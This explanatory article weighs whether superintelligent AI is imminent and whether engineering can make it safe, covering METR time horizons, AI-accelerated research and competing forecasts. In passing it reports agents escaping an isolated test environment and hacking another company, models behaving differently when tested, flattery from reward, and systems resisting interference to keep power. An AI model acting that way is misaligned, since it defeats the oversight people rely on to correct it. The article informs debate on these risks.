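# Superintelligent AI: imminent threat or engineering problem?

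## What the dispute is about

Superintelligent AI would greatly exceed the best humans in nearly all cognitive tasks, from scientific research and programming to strategy and persuasion. No such system exists as of December 2026. Several leading companies intend to build one, and people who study AI disagree about how soon they might succeed, how dangerous the result would be, and whether the methods that made aircraft safe would also work on it. A person can consistently believe that superintelligent AI is both an imminent threat and an engineering problem, or neither, because the two descriptions concern different questions, but much public argument treats them as alternatives.

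### The main terms

The words "nearly all" in the definition of superintelligence exclude programs that do only one kind of job. Chess programs have beaten every human player for about two decades, and AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program, has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, but neither is superintelligent in this sense.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar than superintelligence. It is AI that matches skilled humans across most cognitive (mental rather than physical) tasks, though definitions vary. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that drew on more than 100 experts, defines AGI as AI that equals or surpasses humans on "all or almost all cognitive tasks". Moving from "most" to "almost all" could shift a forecast by years, so a predicted date for AGI means little without the definition used.

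Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Bengio and colleagues use the word a little more broadly, for a system's tendency to act in line with human intentions, values or norms, where the humans may be the developer, the user or society as a whole. A model could therefore do what its developer intends and still be misaligned with its users and society.

Loss of control occurs when people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. It could be active, if the system undermines oversight, or passive, if people rely on AI for so many decisions that they no longer direct what happens. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who gave the term its standard definition, applies it in *Existential Risk* to threats of extinction and of "permanent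 and drastic destruction" of the potential for a good future. The two ideas overlap but are not the same. People might regain control of a runaway system after it had done great harm, and a dictator with perfectly obedient AI could end everyone else's say over the future while keeping control of the AI.

### How current models learn and act

In ordinary software, a programmer writes the instructions. Today's leading AI models are neural networks, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The model's abilities lie in those strengths, which are numbers called weights that nobody sets by hand.

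Bengio and colleagues describe how AI models are trained in stages. In pre-training, developers feed a network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights whenever it gets something wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and produces a model with broad knowledge that isn't specialised for a particular task. In post-training, developers shape the model's behaviour by showing it examples of good work and by using reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The reward may come from human ratings or from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. Many models also learn to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer.

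Developers turn a model into an agent by connecting it to software that gives it memory, a web browser and control of a computer. A user states a goal in plain language. The model proposes an action, and the software carries it out and returns the result to the model as new input. An agent fixing a faulty program might read the code, change a line, run the tests, read the error message and try again many times, without anyone approving each step.

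Developers train a model by rewarding behaviour and observing the results, without writing its aims into it as a list that someone could inspect. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) finds no scientific guarantee that agents will follow their instructions, and mounting evidence that some already break them. These findings alone do not show that such systems cannot be made safe. Doctors rely on some drugs that nobody fully understands, and trials make those drugs acceptably safe. Whether trials would work as well for superintelligent AI is part of the dispute.

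### Four questions in one

The argument over superintelligent AI runs together at least four questions:

1. How soon could it arrive?
2. If it arrives, how likely is it to cause a catastrophe?
3. How bad would that catastrophe be?
4. Can people make it safe as they make other technology safe, by specifying what they want, testing what they built and repairing what fails?

Contributors to the review by Bengio and colleagues disagree about how fast AI capabilities will improve, how severe the risks could become and whether current safeguards will be enough. Expert views on the likelihood of losing control of AI range from "implausible" to likely enough to deserve attention now.

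Mixing up timing and likelihood causes a good deal of confusion, because a single headline number can hide both. Roughly speaking:

P(catastrophe by 2040) = P(superintelligence by 2040) × P(catastrophe by 2040, given superintelligence by then)

Two forecasters can agree on the overall risk from superintelligence while disagreeing about how likely it is to arrive and how dangerous it would be. In an imaginary example, Ana gives superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2040 and a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe if it does. Ben gives it a 50% chance of arriving by then and a 10% chance of catastrophe if it does. Both put the overall risk at 5%. If new results convinced them that superintelligence would certainly arrive by 2040, Ana's estimate would rise to 50%, but Ben's would rise only to 10%. A survey that recorded only their overall estimates would miss this difference.

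Severity is a separate matter. The "loss of control" scenarios that researchers discuss vary widely, and some experts take seriously outcomes as extreme as the marginalisation or extinction of humanity. Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely may still rank it among the most important risks because so much is at stake. The speed of the harm matters too. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh separates decisive risks, in which a superintelligent system causes an abrupt catastrophe, from accumulative ones, in which a series of smaller disruptions wears down society until it breaks down. Slow damage leaves people time to repair it if they notice it, but extinction is irreversible.

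*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, an international research agenda, describes the development of trustworthy AI in engineering terms, as defining the system's purpose, building it, and then verifying that it works as specified. Each step has a known difficulty. The stated objective can be a poor proxy for what people want (goal misspecification). For example, rewarding a model for answers that users like can produce flattery. A model can also learn an aim that fits all its training examples but is wrong in new situations (goal misgeneralisation). Verification is difficult because models now often recognise when they are being tested, so good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of good behaviour in use.

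An optimist sees three named classes of fault, each with people working on it. A pessimist accepts this view of the first two but not the third, because an AI system, unlike a bridge, may behave differently when it is being inspected. Both can agree that the stakes are high. The Singapore agenda lists the assessment of loss-of-control risk among its research topics, alongside the evaluation of ordinary systems.

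### Imminent, an engineering problem, or both

People disagree about whether superintelligent AI will arrive soon and whether engineering is the kind of work that would make it safe. Yes-or-no answers to these two questions give four positions, and each has had a prominent defender.

| | Ordinary engineering can make it safe | Ordinary engineering is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| **Soon** (about ten years or less) | Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI. In 2023 he and two colleagues projected that superintelligence might arrive within ten years. In a January 2025 essay he called gradual release, and learning from experience, the best way to make AI safe. | Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic. In September 2026 he put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years above 10%, and said that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. |
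| **Distant** | Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. In 2024 he put human-level AI at least a decade away, probably much more, and expected safety to come from careful engineering and repeated refinement, as it did for jet airliners. | Nick Bostrom, in 2014. He thought that expert surveys gave too little weight to late arrival dates, and warned that a system might behave well under test until it was too strong to stop. |

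Some of these statements fit the two positions only loosely. Hubinger said there was no plan, which is a weaker claim than saying no plan could work. Altman and his colleagues also wrote in 2023 that the world could not merely react, given the possibility of existential risk. A forecast from 2014 or 2024 also does not show what its author expects now.

Still, the table separates people whom a division into two camps would group together. LeCun and Bostrom both expected superintelligent AI to be a long way off. But LeCun saw little sense in working urgently on controlling machines that nobody yet knew how to design, while Bostrom wanted to use the time because the problem looked too hard to leave until the machines existed.

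How soon superintelligence will arrive and whether ordinary engineering can make it safe are logically independent questions, but in practice the first affects the second. Jet airliners became safe over decades of flights, crashes and redesigns. If that is the right model for AI, an early arrival leaves less time for the process to work. A problem that ordinary engineering can solve may still be unsolved when superintelligence arrives, so anyone who calls superintelligence both imminent and an engineering problem has to explain how the work would be finished in time.

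### From Turing to the White House

The worry that machines will surpass their makers is older than the computer. The novelist Samuel Butler predicted in 1863 that machines would one day hold supremacy over the world. The mathematician Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, made a similar prediction in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme. He reasoned that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should at some stage expect them to take control.

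I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, described how machines could come to far surpass people. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces the idea to a 1959 paper, but the famous version is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. This process, now called recursive self-improvement, would produce an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good added that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Most later work on alignment concerns that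 condition. Good wanted the machine built early, and thought human survival depended on it.

For decades, the idea that superintelligent AI could be dangerous received little mainstream attention. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) changed that, largely by explaining how such an AI could be dangerous without malice. He argued that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. He also argued that agents with very different final goals would share intermediate aims, such as staying in operation and gaining resources, a claim known as instrumental convergence. By 2015, Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates and Elon Musk had publicly voiced concern.

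ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, brought the question to public attention. In March 2023 an open letter called for a halt to the training of advanced models until proper regulation was in place. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk, which said that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 100 professors of AI signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited living computer scientists. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed.

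Critics objected that the statement drew attention away from harms already happening, and that companies stood to gain if the public believed their products were that powerful. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, replied that societies can manage several risks at once. The statement gives no date, probability or remedy, so people who disagreed about all three could sign it.

In 2026 the subject became a central political issue. In June President Trump signed an order that encourages developers to give the US government and some infrastructure operators access to advanced models 30 days before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Earlier drafts had set 90 days. On 1 July the United Nations (2026) released its scientific panel's first report and warned that safeguards could not keep pace with AI's growing capabilities.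 Also in July, OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing in an isolated environment had reached the internet and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. In September Anthropic researchers issued public warnings.

At the end of September, Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." On the same day, Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for all AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*), so the phrase may now refer to an ordinary chatbot in an official American document.

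## How soon superintelligent AI could arrive

Forecasts of when superintelligent AI will arrive rely mainly on measurements of how quickly AI models are improving at long, difficult tasks and estimates of how much AI is speeding up its own development. Some forecasters who extrapolate from this evidence expect AI to take over AI research in 2027. Others doubt that the trends will last, or that skill at software and AI research will carry over to all other intellectual tasks.

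### How METR measures time horizons

The best-known measure of progress is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long they take a skilled human.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to how long the task takes a person, and finds the task length at which that chance is 50%. It also reports the length for an 80% chance, which is always shorter.

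Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so a two-hour time horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for two hours. An agent's results on the same task can also vary, so the horizon doesn't mean that it can do half of all two-hour tasks and always fails at the rest. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the others.

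When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the best models had a time horizon of about an hour, and the figure had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Later work found faster growth in recent years. For *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and retested 14 models. The estimated doubling time fell from 165 to 131 days for models released since 2023, and from 109 to 89 days for those released since 2024. Changing the tasks therefore shortened the estimates by about 20%, although the models were mostly the same.

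By May 2026 even the larger set of tasks was too easy to measure the best models, and METR warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. It built harder tasks, also with checkable answers. Using these, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours, and that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

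### Extrapolating the trend

If time horizons keep doubling at a fixed rate, the horizon after t months is:

h(t) = h0 × 2^(t/d)

Here h0 is the starting horizon and d is the doubling time in months. A working month is about 167 hours, or 6.2 times 27 hours, so going from a 27-hour horizon to a one-month horizon takes about 2.6 doublings.

| Length of task | Doublings from 27 hours | If doubling takes 3.6 months | If doubling takes 7 months |
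|---|---|---|---|
| A working month (167 hours) | 2.6 | 9.5 months | 18 months |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | 6.2 | 22 months | 43 months |

Counting from November 2026, models would reach month-long software tasks in about September 2027 at the faster rate and in mid-2028 at the slower one.

Errors in the starting figure matter less than errors in the doubling time. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's earlier data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's human times were consistently too high or too low. An error of that size equals 1.2 doublings and would move the September 2027 date by about four months.

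The extrapolation also assumes that the doubling time stays fixed. An exponential curve fits METR's data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line does, and METR has seen no sign of a slowdown. But the trend could level off without much warning, because an S-shaped curve, which rises quickly and then flattens, looks much like an exponential in its early part. METR points out that small differences in the early data would lead to very different estimates of such a curve's ceiling.

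A bigger gap lies between long software tasks and superintelligence. Using the trend as a forecast requires deciding which time horizon is long enough, and nobody knows. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit forecasting group, used METR's data to predict when a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In August 2026, three of its members said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this method had "huge weaknesses" (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). They did not know what time horizon such an AI would have, or even whether it would be finite. People also disagreed strongly about whether the trend should get steeper as models improve, and that assumption could change the predicted date enormously.

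### Why tasks with checkable answers may mislead

METR's time-horizon tasks are self-contained, come with clear instructions and have answers that software can score. Most jobs aren't like that. An engineer, for example, relies on earlier conversations and knowledge of the company's code, and has to satisfy people who may not have decided what they want. METR compares its two-hour tasks to two hours of work by a new employee or a freelance contractor. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time.

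The difference matters even more because developers train models with reinforcement learning, which works best when a computer can check the answers and reward the model for millions of attempts without a person judging them. The research group Epoch AI found signs that AI progress had sped up on three measures that mostly cover programming and mathematics. It warned that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

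In METR's earlier work, agents did worse on messier tasks, and their scores fell substantially when people judged the whole result instead of running automatic tests on it. The November update included tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, so the weakness may be temporary.

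Epoch AI found a similar shortfall when it gave six models real tasks from its own staff, as Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, even though two of them, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, rank highest on its index of general capability.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) makes the most detailed case against relying on time horizons. Using data that OpenAI and Google have published about how their staff use AI, he calculates that the horizons forecasters infer from benchmark scores, at an 80% success rate, are 33 times as long as those seen inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those seen inside Google.

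If real work lags behind the benchmarks by a constant factor of 33, it is only about five doublings behind, or a year and a half at METR's current rate. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening. Between June and October 2026, the horizon inside OpenAI grew much more slowly than the benchmarks would suggest. If that continues, real-world work could lag by many years.

A few months of data from one company can't settle the matter. The comparison is also imperfect, because METR knows that its tasks can be done, while some of what staff ask an AI to do may be impossible. If a fifth of the requests were impossible, even a perfect system would succeed only 80% of the time. Naam considers this objection and the possibility that Anthropic, which has published less detailed data, is far ahead of the others.

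### How AI could speed up its own development

The extrapolations so far are based on a steady rate of progress. AI that did AI research could change that rate through the recursive self-improvement Good described in 1965.

More capable AI adds research effort, but further improvements may get harder to find, because researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first. A simple model from the economics of growth combines both effects:

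(dA/dt)/A = c × A^(λ−β)

A is software capability, meaning how much useful work AI can do with a fixed amount of computing power. The left side is the growth rate of A, and c is a constant that sets the pace. λ (lambda) is the return to research effort. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the speed of progress, but λ is lower if extra researchers duplicate each other's work. β (beta) is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. A appears on the right side because AI is doing the research, so when A doubles, research effort doubles too.

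Each time A doubles, its growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(λ−β). If λ−β is 0.5, growth becomes 1.41 times as fast, so the next doubling takes 0.71 times as long. If it is −0.5, the next doubling takes 1.41 times as long. These small differences build up. Suppose that the first doubling takes six months:

| λ−β | Length of each doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 times the last | About 20 months |
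| 0 | The same as the last | 5 years |
| −0.5 | 1.41 times the last | About 37 years |

Ten doublings would make the software about a thousand times as capable. AI improves AI in every row of the table, but an intelligence explosion occurs only if λ is greater than β. Someone can therefore accept that AI already helps build better AI and still expect no explosion.

The model is too simple to take literally. With λ−β at 0.5, the equation gives infinite capability after about 20.5 months, so some limit it omits would have to slow growth before then. The model also doesn't predict what software a thousand times as capable could do. And λ and β are hard to estimate, because the evidence comes mostly from research done by humans, and the returns to research done by AI may differ.

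### Whether computing power limits the loop

One important objection is that AI research needs computing power as well as researchers. AI companies learn what works by running experiments on expensive chips, and the largest experiments take weeks or months. Better software doesn't immediately produce more chips or the power stations to run them. If a company had a thousand times as many AI researchers but the same number of chips, most of the researchers would spend their time waiting to run experiments.

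Suppose thinking and coding take up half of a research project, and waiting for experiments takes up the other half. An AI that did the thinking and coding instantly would only double the pace. To go faster, it would have to learn as much from fewer or smaller experiments. In the growth model, a shortage of chips means extra effort achieves less, which lowers λ and could push λ−β below zero.

Companies could ease the shortage for a while by moving chips from serving customers to research, though they can only move the same chips once. One AI researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) thought that $100,000 of computing power might do research worth $1 million in salaries.

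Better judgement about which experiments to run, which researchers call "research taste", would help for longer. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) measured it by comparing Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 24 human experts on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed the experiments and drew conclusions, while the same coding agent ran the experiments each time so that differences in programming skill would not affect the result. Opus 5.5 used computing power for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempt on each task. That efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

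This is strong evidence against the idea that computing power will stop the loop right away. If AI learns more from each experiment, the same chips can produce more progress. Computing power is still a limit, though. Eight tasks are a small sample of AI research, and answering some questions about the largest models may require training a very large model.

### Evidence that the loop has started

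AI companies now use their own models for a large share of their research. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Claude models made the ratings behind this estimate. The estimate does not measure how much Claude sped up the research. The speedup could be less than 26% if Claude took over the easiest tasks first, or more if it also did work that nobody would otherwise have had time for.

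In the same month, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives March 2028 as the target for a full automated AI researcher. The company expects overall progress to speed up less than its output of code and experiments, because research has many potential bottlenecks. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

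METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes an experiment to measure the speed-up. The organisers randomly assigned people to use one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours to make the same fine-tuning program run faster. (Fine-tuning means giving a trained model further training.) People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Random assignment makes it more likely that the difference came from the model rather than the skill of the people using it. But this was a pilot with a single task, and it compared one AI with another, not with working unaided.

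METR made a broader estimate in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), with access to internal evidence from Anthropic. According to the summary by the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of this acceleration, and saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent more.

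Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Still, METR is an outside organisation that saw the evidence, so its finding of a substantial speed-up is better support than a company's own statement would be.

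Progress at OpenAI also appears to have sped up, as measured by pretraining loss, a score for how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Lower is better. In November 2026, OpenAI published its record of this loss, measured on its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR calculated that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the amount of data and computing power used in training, would suggest a slowdown. The figures don't show how much of the improvement came from AI doing research and how much from people having good ideas, but they make it harder to argue that progress in pretraining has run out.

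Together, these findings make it likely that AI is already speeding up AI research. They are much weaker evidence on whether λ is greater than β. To find that out, researchers would need to see whether the speed-up keeps growing as models improve, and the clearest signs of acceleration are less than a year old.

### What 25 AI researchers said

In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 AI researchers about the automation of their own work. The group included people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and several universities. Twenty of the 25 named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

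Most of the 25 interviewees expected AI to develop from a tool that speeds up programmers into a collaborator that handles parts of a project while people choose the direction, and finally into a system that carries out whole research projects alone. Beyond that, their predictions diverged. *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026), a later article about the interviews, reports that 12 of the 21 people who clearly addressed the question expected AI to match human researchers through continued scaling, which means training larger models with more data and computing power. But 16 of the 25 expressed doubt at some point about positive feedback, the "recursive" part of recursive self-improvement.

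A researcher might fear what would happen if automated AI research led to runaway growth, while thinking that it probably won't. In the growth model, runaway growth requires λ−β to be positive, and this researcher is unsure whether it is.

The most common reason interviewees gave for doubting that self-improvement would come soon was that AI might first need a breakthrough, for example in memory, creativity or research taste. TasteVal's results, which came out a year after the interviews, weaken the case that research taste requires a breakthrough, but choosing a good experiment is easier than coming up with an idea that changes the field. Nobody can reliably recognise such ideas in advance, so developers have no answer key for training a model to produce them.

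Researchers at universities were more sceptical than those at AI companies. The interviewees suggested that people who believe in the technology are more likely to join the companies, that company staff have seen models beat expectations before the public has, and that companies have a financial interest in hype. The second and third explanations could both be true, though the second is a reason for outsiders to trust company researchers more and the third is a reason to trust them less.

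The count of 20 out of 25 comes from a small and unusual group. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, most of whom didn't take part. They found seven participants through published work on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, eight through related conference workshops, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. People who already thought the subject important were probably more willing to spend an hour discussing it. The reasons participants gave are more useful than the percentages.

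Progress may also be hard to track from outside. Of the 20 people who clearly addressed whether companies would release AI capable of AI research, half expected companies to keep it for internal use and only four expected a public release. METR's 27-hour time horizon is for public models, so companies may already have internal models with longer ones.

### Two forecasts more than twenty years apart

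Two groups published forecasts in 2026 that seem incompatible. The AI Futures Project expects AI to automate AI research in 2027 and thinks AI may well surpass top experts at almost everything that same year. The median forecast for a form of AGI was 2050 on an expert panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make accurate predictions.

In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (2025), Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues tell a detailed story in which AI begins to automate its own research and becomes superintelligent. They thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were later. Their forecasts have since moved both later and earlier. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace all of a company's software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

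In November 2026 the group sharply shortened its forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this roughly as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

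The biggest reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI is making overall progress there 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. They stress that this is a much bigger effect than making each employee 1.7 times as productive, because the pace of research also depends on computing power. Even in their most aggressive earlier forecast, the chance of such a speed-up by November 2026 was less than 4%.

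The group then estimated the arrival date of the superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

- A straight-line projection of recent gains in research taste gives July or September 2027, depending on how it treats uncertainty.
- A projection of Anthropic's figures for how much of its research is automated gives late 2027.
- A projection of how much faster staff say AI makes their own work gives the middle of 2028.
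- The group's full model, restricted to cases that match the 1.7 figure, gives a median of February 2027. The date is later if the model also has to match a smaller speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026.

The agreement between these dates is weaker support for them than it appears, because much of the evidence comes from one company and two of the methods rely heavily on METR's estimate of that company's speed-up. If the true speed-up is at the low end of METR's range, both of those methods give later dates. The group published quickly because it thought the subject urgent, and warned that the modelling may contain errors.

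The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. The survey ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. In the survey, AGI means AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. It must also be on sale and cost no more than five times as much as the human labour.

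The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert's date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The median superforecaster's date was 2047, the same year that AI researchers gave for human-level AI in a large 2023 survey.

The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. Including it, the median expert gave AGI roughly a 40% chance of arriving by 2050 and a 20% chance by 2039, about 13 years away, while the AI Futures Project gives a 35–65% chance of something more capable within about 13 months.

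#### Where the gap comes from

Definitions explain part of the difference between the forecasts. An AI that is superb at AI research might still be a poor lawyer or negotiator, so the forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 doesn't contradict the panel. The panel also requires AI to do well in every mainly non-physical occupation, so the date depends on the last occupation it masters. The price limit and the wait for most panellists to agree could delay the date further. But the AI Futures Project also forecasts AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks, which is a higher standard of skill than the 90th percentile. Definitions can't explain why the group expects that so much sooner. Slow adoption can't explain the gap either, since the panel's question was about what AI on the market can do, not how many employers use it.

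The dates of the surveys probably account for a year or two of the gap. The panel answered about six months before the AI Futures Project's update, so it didn't have METR's assessment, TasteVal or the recent data on pretraining loss. In August, Kokotajlo had the shortest timelines in his group, and gave even odds that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. By November, all his co-authors thought 2027 likely. The panel might have changed its forecast too, but its earlier answers suggest a smaller shift. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the average expert's rating of AI's likely impact by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale.

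Most of the gap therefore seems to come from different views about bottlenecks. If automating AI research quickly produces much better AI, and that AI soon learns to do everything else, there may be only months between a superhuman AI researcher and AI that beats experts in every field. The AI Futures Project expects this. Lifland and colleagues cite a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which superintelligence arrives in around a year, assuming that better software alone can keep the loop accelerating. The interval could instead last decades if λ−β is negative, chips run short, or AI needs years of experience in each profession. The panel's wide range, from 2039 to 2065, is consistent with at least some of these obstacles being serious.

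#### How the panel's short-range forecasts fared

The panel also predicted the longest time horizon that any model would reach at an 80% success rate by the end of 2026, which is easier to check than a forecast for 2050. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey began. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3.

On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The panel had expected most of that progress to take until the end of the year. METR's 27 hours is for a 50% success rate, so it can't be compared directly with these forecasts. If the 80% horizon has kept doubling every 3.6 months since May, it will be about 14 hours by the end of December, four times what the experts predicted. Even with a doubling time of seven months, it would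 be nearly seven hours.

The panel's forecasts for an eight-hour horizon at 80% success also look too slow. The median expert gave a 50% chance of models reaching it by 2030, and the median superforecaster gave the same chance by 2028. Starting from the May result, models would reach it around October 2026 at the faster rate and around the end of February 2027 at the slower one.

Some people closer to the work have instead overestimated progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a METR staff member guessed early in 2026 that by the end of the year agents would have a time horizon of over 100 hours on software tasks like METR's. The time horizon measured in November was far shorter, at 27 hours, but METR's new tasks are harder, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

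The panel underestimated how fast AI's time horizons would grow, which is a good reason to think that its dates for AGI are too late. It is unclear by how much, because the panel made that error on software tasks with checkable answers, where AI has improved fastest, and its definition of AGI also covers the occupations where AI has improved most slowly.

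## The argument that superintelligent AI would be dangerous

An early arrival date is alarming only if superintelligent AI would be dangerous once it existed. The best-known argument that it would be has five premises:

1. AI capability will not stop at the human level.
2. Superintelligent systems will pursue goals.
3. Current training methods do not reliably produce the goals that developers intend.
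4. Most unintended goals would give a system reasons to gain power and resist interference.
5. A superintelligent system in conflict with people would prevail.

If all five hold, anyone who builds superintelligent AI with today's methods should expect people to lose control of it, and perhaps to die. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has studied the problem for two decades, makes the most uncompromising case in *The Problem* (2024). MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments act soon and aggressively. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute who had earlier worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50% in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026).

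### Ability beyond the human level

MIRI sees no reason why the human brain should be anywhere near the limit of intelligence. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. The birth canal limited how large evolution could make the brain, but a company can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. In three days, DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero went from knowing nothing about the board game Go to playing it better than any person.

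The psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) objects in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* that this argument wrongly treats intelligence as a single quantity that can be extrapolated from animals to people to superintelligence. He argues that any intelligent system solves some problems well and others badly, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

Scott Alexander, the blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied that the argument needs only the everyday sense of the word. GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, later models will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and nobody has shown why progress should stop just short of the human level. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, adds that the models that translate best also tend to be the best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics, often without specific training in those skills. Alexander has the stronger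 argument here. Pinker doubted in 2023 that the models of the day would improve exponentially, and they have since improved enormously. But Pinker's point about observation and experiment still matters, because a system that has to run experiments can't do everything as fast as it can think.

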